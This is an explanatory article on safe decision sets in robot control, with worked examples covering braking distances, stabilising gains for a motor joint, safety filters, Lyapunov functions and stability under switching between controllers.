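# Safe decision sets in robotics: keeping every action within what is stable and safe

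## What a safe decision set is and why every action must lie in it

In robotics and control theory, a safe decision set is the set of actions that a controller or learning algorithm can take at a given step without breaking a safety constraint. The constraint can be a wall, a limit on joint speed, or the requirement that a walking robot stay upright. The standard example is closed-loop stability, where a command or new controller setting belongs to the set only if the robot stays near its target after a small push. Every action must lie in the set, even while the robot is still learning.

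That last requirement explains much of the recent interest. A learning algorithm improves by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on real hardware a few of those actions can destroy the machine. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reported that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, guided by a numerical reward.) The safe set is hard to find because it depends on the robot's physics, which engineers rarely know exactly.

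### States, actions and stability

A robot's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. The state of a cart on a straight track is its position and speed; a flying robot's state also includes its orientation and rates of rotation. At each step the controller chooses an action, which may be a motor torque, an acceleration or a new setting of the controller itself. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A controller is therefore a policy, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words for the same thing. The robot and the controller that reacts to its measured state form a closed loop.

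Feedback can steady a machine or destabilize it, depending on how strongly the controller corrects errors. Suppose a controller measures how far a joint is from its target and removes half of the error at each step. An error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If the controller instead corrects by three times the error, the joint overshoots to 16 degrees on the other side of the target, then swings back to 32 degrees on the original side, and the arm soon hits its stops. Control theorists call a target state stable if the controlled robot stays near it after a small push, and asymptotically stable if the robot also returns to it. Both properties are usually local, meaning they hold for pushes up to some size.

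Nobody can watch a robot forever to check that it is stable, so the usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a number V(x) that resembles energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and larger the farther the state x is from the target. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the target is stable if V never rises from one step to the next. It is asymptotically stable if V falls at every step, and falls faster the farther the state is from the target. For the controller that halves the error, V can be the squared error, which runs 64, 16, 4, 1. For the overcorrecting controller, it runs 64, 256, 1024. The method is useful because checking how V changes in a single step is enough to establish long-run behavior, and safety has a similar test.

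### A fixed set, and a set that depends on the state

The simplest safe decision set is the same at every step. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) study this form in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, where the action u must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, written Au ≤ b. For example, if two motors share a battery and their currents together may not exceed 10 amperes, the set contains every pair of currents that sums to 10 or less, whatever the robot is doing. Chaudhary and Kalathil name closed-loop stability as the robotics case, and they point out that the designer may lack the robot model needed to determine the set. The stabilising gains of a controller (the numbers that fix how strongly it reacts to an error) can form such a fixed set, and an algorithm can learn such a set from data when the model is missing.

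A moving robot usually needs a safe set that depends on its state rather than a fixed one, because an acceleration that is harmless in the middle of a hall can cause a collision one metre from the wall. The set of safe actions in state x is usually written U_s(x).

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) starts from a failure set, the states that the robot must never enter, such as a car being off the highway or a drone being on the ground. All other states make up the constraint set. Some actions are unsafe even though the next state lies in the constraint set, and U_s(x) must exclude them, as the example of a cart in front of a wall shows.

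### The cart in front of the wall

A cart rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and its controller picks a new acceleration every 0.1 s. If the controller picks full acceleration when the cart is 0.5 m from the wall, the cart is still 0.28 m away after 0.1 s. A rule that only checks for a collision before the next decision would therefore allow this action. But the cart is now moving at 2.4 m/s and needs 0.72 m to stop, so no later action can prevent a crash. At 2 m/s, the rule excludes full acceleration only when the wall is less than 0.22 m away, although the cart needs 0.5 m to stop even under full braking.

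*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) works through the same scene with a car. It calls the states in which the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it "inevitable collision states". These states exist because of inertia. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains that a limit on position alone ignores speed, and that a motor of limited force cannot stop a moving body instantly. That paper therefore adds the stopping distance to the limit.

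For the cart, the stopping distance from speed v under braking b is v²/(2b), which determines the safe set of states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that a robot moving away from a wall is safe at any distance, while a robot approaching it is safe only if its distance is at least v²/(2b). The safe set is the constraint set without the doomed states.

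The braking-distance rule works because the set it describes is control-invariant, meaning that every state in the set has an available action that keeps the next state in the set. For the cart, that action is full braking, which shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount. If the cart starts in the set and the controller always picks an action that keeps it there, such an action will exist at every later step. The controller can therefore keep the cart safe for ever by checking only the next state at each step. Hsu and colleagues call a control-invariant set that contains no failure state a safe set. Their maximal safe set is the largest such set and contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever.

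With the maximal safe set S in hand, the definition of the safe decision set is short: U_s(x) contains the actions that put the next state in S. For the cart this is school algebra. Let p be the distance to the wall and a the acceleration, positive towards the wall. After 0.1 s the speed is 2 + 0.1a and the distance is p − 0.2 − 0.005a. That distance must be at least the new stopping distance:

p − 0.2 − 0.005a ≥ (2 + 0.1a)² / 8

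Multiplying by 800 and collecting terms gives a² + 44a + 560 − 800p ≤ 0, and the largest acceleration that satisfies it is

a = −22 + √(800p − 76)

At 0.8 m the root is √564, about 23.75, so the largest safe acceleration is about 1.75 m/s². The lower end of the range is always −4 m/s², the limit of the brakes, because the inequality allows even harder braking.

| Distance at 2 m/s | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | State after the largest one |
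|---|---|---|
| 0.94 m | −4 to 4 | 0.72 m, 2.40 m/s |
| 0.8 m | −4 to about 1.75 | 0.59 m, 2.17 m/s |
| 0.6 m | −4 to about −1.9 | 0.41 m, 1.81 m/s |
| 0.5 m | −4 only | 0.32 m, 1.60 m/s |
| under 0.5 m | none | |

Beyond 0.94 m, the wall does not restrict the next step. Closer in, the set shrinks quickly, and at 0.6 m even coasting for one step makes a collision unavoidable. At 0.5 m only one action remains. If the controller takes it and keeps braking, the cart is 0.32, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 m from the wall at the next four steps and comes to rest just as it touches the wall. Closer than 0.5 m, the safe decision set is empty, and control engineers call such a step infeasible. A controller that starts in a safe state and always chooses from U_s(x) never reaches this point.

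Hsu and colleagues caution that in step-by-step models, safety must also hold between the steps. The cart meets this condition because it rolls towards the wall for the whole tenth of a second, so it is closest at the end of the step. A robot arm that swings past an obstacle within one step is closest partway through, so checking only the end of the step could miss a collision.

Any control-invariant set inside the constraint set could replace the maximal one, but a smaller set can forbid actions that are safe. For example, an engineer could plan with only half the braking power, so that the cart must keep at least v²/4 from the wall. This set is also control-invariant, but at 1.2 m and 2 m/s it forbids any increase in speed, whereas the maximal set permits all accelerations up to 4 m/s². At the extreme, the set of motionless, collision-free positions is safe, but Hsu and colleagues remark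 that a robot that stands still is of little use to a customer. For most robots, the main difficulty is therefore finding a safe set large enough to work in.

### At every step, or on average

Much of reinforcement learning uses a looser constraint. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget, a formulation called a constrained Markov decision process. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to this formulation because it permits rare catastrophic failures in individual runs.

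Measuring safety by a sum over time has a further weakness. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common measure of safety during learning that adds up, over all training runs, the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. Runs below budget then cancel runs above it, so an algorithm can alternate between the two and still score zero. Online optimisation, where an algorithm chooses a sequence of actions against changing costs, has a similar notion called the long-term constraint. Chaudhary and Kalathil cite an algorithm whose total violation over T steps can grow like T to the power 3/4. The average violation per step then tends to zero, which may be good enough for a communications network but not for a robot, because a single early violation can make it fall.

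Costs can be averaged over time or over runs, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish the two in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of their seven formulations limits the expected cost at every time step, so a bad run is acceptable if enough good runs balance it. Another limits the total cost over time and requires every run to respect that limit with probability one. The formulation that matches a safe decision set is strict at every step and in every run. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys this formulation, in which every transition from one state to the next must satisfy a hard limit on its cost.

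Whether a safety constraint should limit the total harm or apply to every action depends on the kind of harm. Energy use, motor wear and passenger discomfort add up, and an hour of gentle driving makes up for a few minutes of rough driving, so a total budget describes them well. Nothing done later can make up for a collision or a loss of stability. Wachi and colleagues advise choosing the formulation by the level of safety the problem requires, and they note that stricter formulations usually lead to a lower reward.

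A total that every run must respect can also be turned into a limit on each step. Wachi and colleagues do this by keeping a running account: subtract what the robot has spent so far, and require that the cost of the next action not exceed the remainder. A battery works like this. The charge left becomes part of the state, and the safe decision set contains the actions that the charge can still pay for. (A robot that must also get home needs more than that, for the same reason that the cart needs its stopping distance.)

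One argument against hard limits is that under large disturbances the controller may find no permissible action, yet it still has to send a command to the motors. Schoellig and colleagues describe the common remedy, a soft constraint, which permits violations but penalizes them. In convex problems, where any local optimum is also the global one, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation gives the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists, so the robot breaks the limit only when it has no alternative.

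### Worst case and high probability

Suppose the cart's brakes deliver anything between 3 and 4 m/s², depending on the floor, instead of exactly 4 as assumed so far. In the worst case, the cart needs 4/6, or 0.67 m, to stop from 2 m/s. The safe decision set at 0.6 m, where the table lists a wide range of actions, is now empty. If the floor gives at least 3.5 m/s² on 99 days out of 100, a designer who accepts the risk on the remaining day can use a stopping distance of 0.57 m, and the cart again has room to stop at 0.6 m.

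The two main types of safety guarantee are worst-case and high-probability. Hsu and colleagues write the uncertainty as a disturbance d, which covers gusts of wind, worn motors and errors in the model. Under a worst-case, or robust, guarantee, the robot avoids failure for every disturbance within stated bounds, so the safe decision set must contain only actions that keep the next state in S for every such d. Under a high-probability guarantee, the robot avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ, when the disturbances follow an assumed distribution. Brunke and colleagues present the same distinction as levels of safety, with hard constraints at the top, then constraints that hold with a given probability, then constraints that the method only encourages through penalties or expected totals.

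Depending on the method, a stated probability of safety may apply to each step or to a whole run. The cart takes 600 steps a minute. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance of a minute without failure is 0.999 to the power 600, or about 55 per cent. Chaudhary and Kalathil require the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the run lies in the safe set.

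Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, such as for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are wary of using them for driving, because the dangerous events are often the improbable ones, which a probabilistic assessment can miss. A worst-case guarantee holds only within its assumed bound. If oil on the floor cuts the cart's braking to 2 m/s², a guarantee that assumed 3 to 4 m/s² no longer holds. Hsu and colleagues don't consider this limitation peculiar to worst-case methods, because they take any safety guarantee to rule out a particular kind of failure only under specified operating conditions. The engineer must judge whether those conditions are realistic. If the bound is widened to cover every accident, the robot can again never move.

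### Safety and stability are different properties

Closed-loop stability is the usual robotics example of a safety constraint, and Brunke and colleagues list stability guarantees among the safety constraints, alongside limits on states and inputs. But Hsu and colleagues argue that neither safety nor stability implies the other. A vacuum cleaner that wanders around an empty room without touching the walls is safe, though it never converges to a fixed position. A controller can also be stable but unsafe. If it parks the cart 5 cm from the wall but first overshoots the target by a fifth of the starting distance, the parking position is asymptotically stable. However, a cart that starts at rest 1 m from the target would need to overshoot by 20 cm, so it hits the wall.

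Over a short distance such as 20 cm, the same controller overshoots by only 4 cm and stays clear of the wall. Stability and safety are linked through the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. A Lyapunov function V can identify parts of this region. Each part consists of all states near the target where V is at most some number c, with c chosen so that V falls at every step from any state in the set. The robot cannot leave such a set, because leaving would require V to rise above c. If c is also small enough that the set contains no failure state, the set is a safe set in the full sense. Hsu and colleagues note that stability analysis often serves as a sufficient condition for safety at all times.

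The Lyapunov condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Many states outside the set may be safe, since a robot can avoid a wall without heading for its target. A safe decision set built from a Lyapunov function therefore tends to be smaller than necessary, but the engineer needs to find only one function to get both stability and safety.

### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes a proposed action if the action is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one, so the policy need not compute safe actions itself. At 0.8 m from the wall, a filter for the cart passes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² unchanged. At 0.6 m, it must replace the same proposal with an acceleration between −4 and −1.9 m/s².

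Hsu, Hu and Fisac state what the best possible filter achieves. Let U_s(x) contain all actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set for every disturbance within the bounds. Their proposition on the "perfect" or least-restrictive filter asserts that a filter with the following properties exists:

- wherever U_s(x) is not empty, the filter's output lies in U_s(x);
- whenever the proposed action already lies in U_s(x), the filter leaves it alone;
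- the filtered robot satisfies the original safety requirement at all times, which presupposes a start in the maximal safe set.

The proposition also states that the best performance any policy can achieve through the filter equals the best performance of any safe policy. A safe policy chooses only actions in U_s(x), so the filter never alters it, and every safe policy remains available. The filter also makes any policy it is applied to safe. Searching over filtered policies therefore covers the same behaviours as searching over safe policies and reaches the same optimum, so a designer can build the filter without knowing the task and train the policy without regard to safety.

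The proposition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. At 0.6 m the filter may choose −1.9, the safe action nearest to the proposal, or −4, the full brake, and it is perfect either way. The choice matters in practice, because Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that switches to an emergency action can make a robot chatter, with the policy repeatedly pushing it towards the boundary and the filter forcing it back.

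Oh and colleagues extended the performance claim to reinforcement learning. They proved that an algorithm trained with a perfect filter never leaves the safe set and that, if it converges to an optimal policy, the filtered policy does as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The perfect filter is the most important assumption, but the proof also requires a safe start, bounded rewards, and rewards and physics that do not change over time. They then tested imperfect filters on a simulated three-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. They used two tasks and ran each method with five random seeds. One filter simulated an emergency manoeuvre before each action to check that the car could still stop. The car had no violations with this filter, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. A second filter relied on a neural network's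 estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods had. When the task was to drive to a goal among pillars, a method with an expected-cost budget had the most violations.

The perfect filter is easy to write down for the cart, but nobody can compute it for most robots. The standard numerical method lays a grid over all possible states, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. For robots with more variables, engineers usually use a smaller safe set that they can find and verify, which restricts the robot's movement more than the perfect filter would.

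## One motor joint: the gains and torques that keep the loop stable

For a single motor joint, an engineer can work out the safe decision set by hand. Suppose the joint holds a short link upright, and let x be the link's angle from the vertical in degrees. Gravity pulls a leaning link further over, and the motor pushes with a torque u, in newton-metres. Every tenth of a second the controller measures x and picks a new torque, and the angle changes according to

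x_next = a·x + b·u, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5

With the motor off, the lean grows by a fifth at each step, so 2 degrees become 2.4, then 2.88. Each newton-metre of motor torque shifts the next angle by half a degree. A real joint also has a speed, but the model can reasonably leave it out if the gears have enough friction to make the speed settle almost at once.

The safe decision set depends on whether the action is a gain, which applies at every later step, or the torque for the next tenth of a second.

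### The stabilising gains

If the torque is proportional to the error, u = −k·x, where k is the gain, the model becomes x_next = (1.2 − 0.5k)·x. Every step then multiplies the angle by the same factor. The link returns to the vertical if that factor is strictly between −1 and 1, which requires a gain strictly between 0.4 and 4.4.

| Gain k | Factor per step | Angles after a start at 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
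| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2, 2.42, 2.66 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −1.6, 1.28, −1.02 |
| 4.4 | −1 | −2, 2, −2 |
| 5 | −1.3 | −2.6, 3.38, −4.39 |

If the gain k is below 0.4, the motor reacts too weakly to overcome gravity, and if k is above 4.4, it overcorrects. At exactly 0.4 or 4.4 the loop is stable but not asymptotically stable, and control theorists usually exclude such gains from the safe set. The same gains are safe at every angle, so the safe decision set is fixed, and two linear inequalities on k describe it.

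Suppose measurements show only that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. A gain is most likely to be too weak when gravity is strongest and the motor weakest, at a = 1.3 and b = 0.4, where stability requires k > 0.75. It is most likely to be too strong at a = 1.1 and b = 0.6, where stability requires k < 3.5. Gains between 0.75 and 3.5 are therefore safe for every model that fits the data. They form the estimated safe decision set, which lies inside the true one.

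Better data widen this set. If both ranges shrink to half their width, to 1.15–1.25 and 0.45–0.55, the safe gains run from 0.56 to 3.9. With poor data, the set can be empty. If b could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the weakest motor would need a gain above 3 and the strongest a gain below 2.33, so no single gain would stabilise every model, even though each model has gains that stabilise it.

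Gains just inside the limits are stable but of little practical use. Suppose small knocks shift the link by up to 0.1 degrees at each step, and the feedback multiplies the angle by a factor f. The lasting error can then reach 0.1/(1 − |f|) degrees. That is 0.2 degrees for a gain of 1.4, but 2 degrees for a gain of 0.5, which makes f 0.95. Schoellig and colleagues describe this property as input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of the starting state dies out, leaving an error that depends on the size of the disturbances. Every gain between 0.4 and 4.4 has this property, though the lasting error grows without bound as the gain approaches either limit.

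### The safe torques

Now let the controller choose each torque directly, with no fixed rule behind it. A Lyapunov function again turns long-run stability into a test of each single step. Take V(x) = x² and require every torque to shrink V to at most 0.81 of its value, which shrinks the angle to at most 0.9 of its size:

|1.2x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.9|x|

At x = 2, the next angle must lie between −1.8 and 1.8, so the allowed torques run from −8.4 to −1.2. At x = 0.2 they run from −0.84 to −0.12, and at the vertical the only allowed torque is zero. Unlike the set of gains, this set of torques depends on the state. It contains exactly the torques that gains between 0.6 and 4.2 would produce, but the controller can choose a different one at every step, by any rule, and the link still returns to the vertical. A learning algorithm can therefore try different torques within the set without making the joint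 unstable.

The worst-case reasoning for gains also applies to torques. With a between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, only torques from about −6.7 to −2 shrink V enough under every model when the joint is at 2 degrees.

If the motor delivers at most 1 newton-metre in either direction, however, the safe decision set at 2 degrees is empty, because the condition requires at least 1.2 newton-metres against the lean. The set is empty only because the engineer demanded too fast a decrease in V, whereas for the cart in front of the wall an empty set meant an unavoidable crash. Full torque still moves the link from 2 to 1.9 degrees in one step, which reduces V to about 0.90 of its previous value. The next two steps bring the link to 1.78 and then 1.64 degrees, and below 1.67 degrees the motor can meet the original condition again.

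The link can recover only from angles with |x| < 2.5 degrees. At full torque, an angle x becomes 1.2x − 0.5 after one step, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2.5. At exactly 2.5 degrees the motor can just hold the link, and from 2.6 the link falls, slowly at first (to 2.62, then 2.64) and then faster. *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022) uses the name "recover region" for the states that bounded inputs can bring to the target in a given number of steps. For this joint, N steps are enough for angles up to 2.5·(1 − 1.2^−N) degrees, which is 0.42 for one step and 2.1 for ten. A link at 2 degrees needs nine steps.

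If the motor limits the torque from the rule u = −k·x to 1 newton-metre, every gain k between 0.4 and 4.4 still brings the link back from any angle below 2.5 degrees, but none does so from further out. If knocks can also push the link outwards by up to 0.1 degrees at every step, the motor can no longer guarantee recovery from 2 degrees. *Robust data-driven control design for linear systems subject to input saturations* (2023) addresses both input limits and disturbances in larger systems, and looks for gains that stabilise the loop regionally, meaning from a limited set of starting states.

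The joint also shows how safety differs from stability. Without knocks, any torque from −1 to just under 0.2 keeps a link at 2 degrees recoverable, but only torques between −1 and −0.8 bring it closer to the vertical. A safety filter that only prevents a fall can therefore allow the policy about six times the range of torques allowed by a filter that requires movement toward the vertical at every step.

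### The same condition in continuous time

Many papers describe a robot by its rate of change instead of its next state. For most motor-driven machines, that rate has the form f(x) + g(x)·u, where f describes how the robot moves without torque and g how strongly each torque acts. By the chain rule, V then changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x) + ∇V(x)·g(x)·u, where ∇V is the list of slopes of V along the state variables. If V must fall at a rate of at least c·V, the condition on the torque is

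(∇V(x)·g(x))·u ≤ −c·V(x) − ∇V(x)·f(x)

At any one state, everything except the action u is a known number, so the condition is linear in u. For a robot with several motors, it allows only the torques on one side of a flat boundary. The condition again has the form Au ≤ b, but A and b now depend on the state and the robot's dynamics. An engineer who does not know the dynamics must estimate A and b from data.

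Because the condition is linear, finding the allowed torque closest to a proposed one is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a robot's computer can solve at every step. Schoellig and colleagues point this out for control barrier functions, which use a condition of the same linear form to keep a robot inside a safe set.

The continuous-time rate of change that matches the joint's step-by-step model is 2x + 5u degrees per second. With V = x² and c = 2, the condition becomes 10xu ≤ −6x², which at 2 degrees allows every torque of −1.2 or below. The earlier interval had the same upper limit, but it also had a lower limit of −8.4. Continuous time needs no lower limit because the controller can remove even a huge torque the moment the link reaches the vertical. A digital controller holds each torque for a tenth of a second, so a torque of −20 would move the link from 2 degrees to −7.6.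 Likewise, every gain k above 0.4 stabilises the joint in continuous time, with no upper limit. A digital controller that uses the continuous condition must therefore sample fast enough or restore the missing limit.

The condition helps only if some action meets it. V is called a control Lyapunov function if, in every state other than the target, some action makes V fall. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed the theory of these functions in the 1980s and 1990s. For the joint with heavy friction, x² is a control Lyapunov function. Now suppose a joint has inertia, its angle from the target is θ, its speed is ω, and its acceleration equals the torque u. The obvious candidate, θ² + ω², fails here. It changes at the rate 2ω(θ + u), which is zero for every torque when the joint is at rest, so no torque meets the condition when the joint is at rest away from its target.

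Adding a cross term fixes this. The function V = θ² + θω + ω² changes at the rate 2θω + ω² + (θ + 2ω)u. When the joint is at rest at θ = 1, the rate is u, so any negative torque makes V fall. The torque affects this rate except where θ = −2ω, and there V falls at a rate of 3ω² anyway. For robots with many joints, finding a suitable function is often the hardest part of the design.

### Two joints and the shape of the set

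With more than one joint, the gain becomes a matrix K, and the set of stabilising gains is no longer a simple interval. Take two copies of the friction-heavy joint, with angles x₁ and x₂ and a motor each. Let each motor react to its own joint with a gain of 1.4, which by itself halves the error at every step. A controller for a real arm usually also has cross gains, through which an error in one joint affects the torque in another. Suppose controller P adds a torque of 4·x₂ to the first motor. The two joints then follow

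x₁_next = 0.5·x₁ + 2·x₂ and x₂_next = 0.5·x₂

Under controller P, the second joint halves its error at each step regardless of the first, and once it has settled, the first settles too, so the loop is stable. Controller Q instead has a cross gain from the first joint to the second, and is equally stable. The closed-loop matrix for P has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the one for Q has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). A closed-loop matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches its characteristic directions, are smaller than 1 in size, and here they all equal 0.5.

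The average of P and Q is unstable. It has half of each cross gain, so if both joints lean by 1 degree, both lean by 1.5 degrees at the next step. Under P an error passes only from the second joint to the first, and under Q only from the first to the second. Under the average it passes back and forth between them and grows. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. P and Q are both stabilising but their average is not, so the set of stabilising gain matrices is not convex in general.

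*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme example with three state variables. Each of the example's two gain matrices brings the state exactly to zero within three steps, but with their average, the state can grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step.

A learner therefore cannot assume that a mixture of two proven controllers is safe, and standard convex optimisation does not apply directly. The set is still connected, meaning that a path within it joins any two members. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi, 2019) proves this for continuous-time systems with one input and one output, where the stabilising state-feedback gains form an open, unbounded and generally nonconvex set. One path from P to Q lowers the cross gain of P to zero and then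 raises the cross gain of Q, with the eigenvalues staying at 0.5 throughout.

Fazel and colleagues studied gradient descent on the linear quadratic regulator, the standard problem of minimising a sum of squared errors and squared torques. This sum rises towards infinity as the gain approaches the edge of the stabilising set, which keeps a learner inside as long as its steps are small. For the single joint, with equal weights and a start at 1 degree, the sum is 3.8 at the best gain of about 1.17, 12.8 at a gain of 0.5 and 117 at 0.41. Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a stabilising gain converges to the best gain despite the lack of convexity, provided the step size is small enough. How small it must be depends partly on the sum at the starting gain.

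The proof by Fazel and colleagues includes a bound on how far a gain can move without losing stability. For the single joint, the bound allows a change of about 0.08 from the best gain and 0.02 from a gain of 0.5. The true margins are 0.77 and 0.1, so the bound is conservative, but it correctly shrinks near the edge of the stable range. Their method also needs a stabilising gain to start from, and they suspect that local search cannot avoid this assumption.

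All of this assumes the controller measures the whole state. If it measures only part, such as a joint's position but not its speed, the set of stabilizing gains can split into separate pieces. Bu and colleagues showed that with one input, one output and n state variables there are at most n/2 pieces, rounded up. With more inputs and outputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, according to *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021). A learner that starts in one piece and moves in small steps cannot reach a better gain in another without passing through unstable gains.

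### Stable at every step, unstable as a whole

Fazel and colleagues evaluate each gain in separate runs, holding it fixed throughout each run. A robot that updates its gains while it moves can become unstable even if every gain it uses is stabilising when held fixed.

Start with the first joint leaning by 1 degree and the second upright, and let controllers Q and P take turns.

| Step | Controller | First joint | Second joint |
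|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Q | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | P | 4.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Q | 2.13 | 9 |
| 4 | P | 19.06 | 4.5 |

The state grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. Under Q alone, the second joint would also have risen to 2 degrees before settling. A stable controller can still produce such temporary growth, but here each switch happens before the error settles, so the next controller starts from the larger error.

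The single joint is immune to this problem. Any gain between 0.4 and 4.4 shrinks |x| at once, so there is no temporary growth to exploit. (If the gains also stay a fixed distance from the two ends, the angle shrinks to zero in whatever order the controller uses them.)

The joint spectral radius of a set of closed-loop matrices is the fastest average growth per step that any order of switching can produce. For P and Q it is about 2.12, which strict alternation achieves. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) explains that a switched linear system is asymptotically stable exactly when this number is below 1. A computer can quickly check whether one matrix is stable, but as of that paper nobody knew whether any algorithm could always decide whether a set of matrices is stable under switching.

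### A common Lyapunov function, or slow change

One remedy is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller in use. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that such a function exists if and only if the system is asymptotically stable under arbitrary switching. P and Q therefore cannot share one. An engineer can instead choose the function first and then allow only controllers that decrease it by a fixed proportion.

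With V = x₁² + x₂², a controller that has a cross gain in one direction only, as P does, qualifies if that gain is below 1.5. This condition excludes P and Q, which have cross gains of 4, although each is stable by itself. But the remaining set is convex, because the condition limits the length of the next state, and an average of two controllers never produces a longer next state than the worse of the two. A learner can then mix these controllers and switch between them freely. The earlier single-torque condition also uses one V throughout.

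If the robot needs both P and Q, it can stay stable by switching less often. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (Dehghan, 2014) states that when all the individual loops are stable, the switched system is stable if each controller stays active long enough. A separate Lyapunov function for each controller shows how long that is. For P, the function is x₁² + 100x₂², which shrinks to at most 0.372 of its value at each step. For Q, the two weights are swapped. At a switch, the new function can be up to 100 times as large as the old one, so the controller must stay active until the decrease makes up for that jump. Four steps are too few, since 0.372⁴ × 100 is about 1.9. Five steps give about 0.7, so the state shrinks from each switch to the next. Five is the minimum here, because alternating every four steps makes the state grow slightly.

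This minimum stay is called the dwell time, a concept that *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) attributes to Morse and Hespanha. They also introduced a looser version, which allows some switches to follow each other quickly as long as the average interval between switches is long enough.

### Sequential strong stability

A dwell time suits a robot that changes between a few fixed controllers. Many learning algorithms instead adjust the gains slightly at every step, so no controller ever stays for five. Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues (2018), in *Online Linear Quadratic Control*, introduced a condition for this case. They first put numbers on stability itself, because a stable gain guarantees convergence but not its speed. A gain matrix K is (κ, γ)-strongly stable if its own norm is at most κ and the closed-loop matrix equals HLH⁻¹, where L has norm at most 1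 − γ and the norms of H and H⁻¹ multiply to at most κ. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.)

The matrix H describes a change of coordinates. In the new coordinates, every step shortens the state by at least the proportion γ. Converting to these coordinates and back can lengthen the state by at most a factor of κ, so after t steps the state is at most κ(1 − γ)^t times its original size. If the second joint is measured in tenths of a degree, each step under controller P shortens the state to at most 0.61 of its length, so P is strongly stable with κ = 10 and γ = 0.39. Cohen and colleagues prove that every stable gain is strongly stable for some κ and γ, but γ can be tiny near the edge of the set. For the single joint with a gain of 0.5, γ is at most 0.05.

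A sequence of gains K₁, K₂, … is sequentially strongly stable if every closed loop has such a decomposition, with matrices H_t and L_t, and

- every K_t has norm at most κ, and every L_t has norm at most 1 − γ;
- every H_t has norm at most β and every H_t⁻¹ norm at most 1/α, with κ = β/α;
- the product H_{t+1}⁻¹H_t has norm at most 1 + γ/2.

The last condition limits how quickly the coordinates can change. Moving from one set of coordinates to the next can lengthen the state by a proportion of at most γ/2, while the step itself shortens it by γ, so the state shrinks by at least γ/2 at every step. P and Q violate this condition because changing from the coordinates of P to those of Q can lengthen the state by a factor of 10, and with γ = 0.39 the limit is a factor of 1.195. A learner that moves gradually between these two coordinate systems needs at least 13 steps. For the single joint, every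 gain can use the same coordinates, so the condition always holds.

Cohen and colleagues used the condition to control a known linear system under random noise when the costs change unpredictably, as energy prices do when heating a building. They measured performance by regret, the learner's total cost minus that of the best fixed strongly stable policy in hindsight, and gave two algorithms whose regret over T steps grows only as √T. The first uses a form of gradient descent to change the policy slightly at each step, and they proved that the resulting sequence of policies is sequentially strongly stable. The second, Follow the Lazy Leader, is closer to a dwell time, since it switches policies only about √T times on average and resets the system after each switch.

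Their guarantee concerns the covariance of the state, which measures how widely noise scatters it. If the steady-state covariance changes by at most η from one policy to the next, the actual covariance eventually comes within 2ηκ²/γ of the current policy's steady-state value. With κ = 10 and γ = 0.39, this is about 513η, so a change of 0.001 per step allows a gap of about 0.5. The bound is loose, and it gets looser quickly as the gains approach the edge of the stabilising set.

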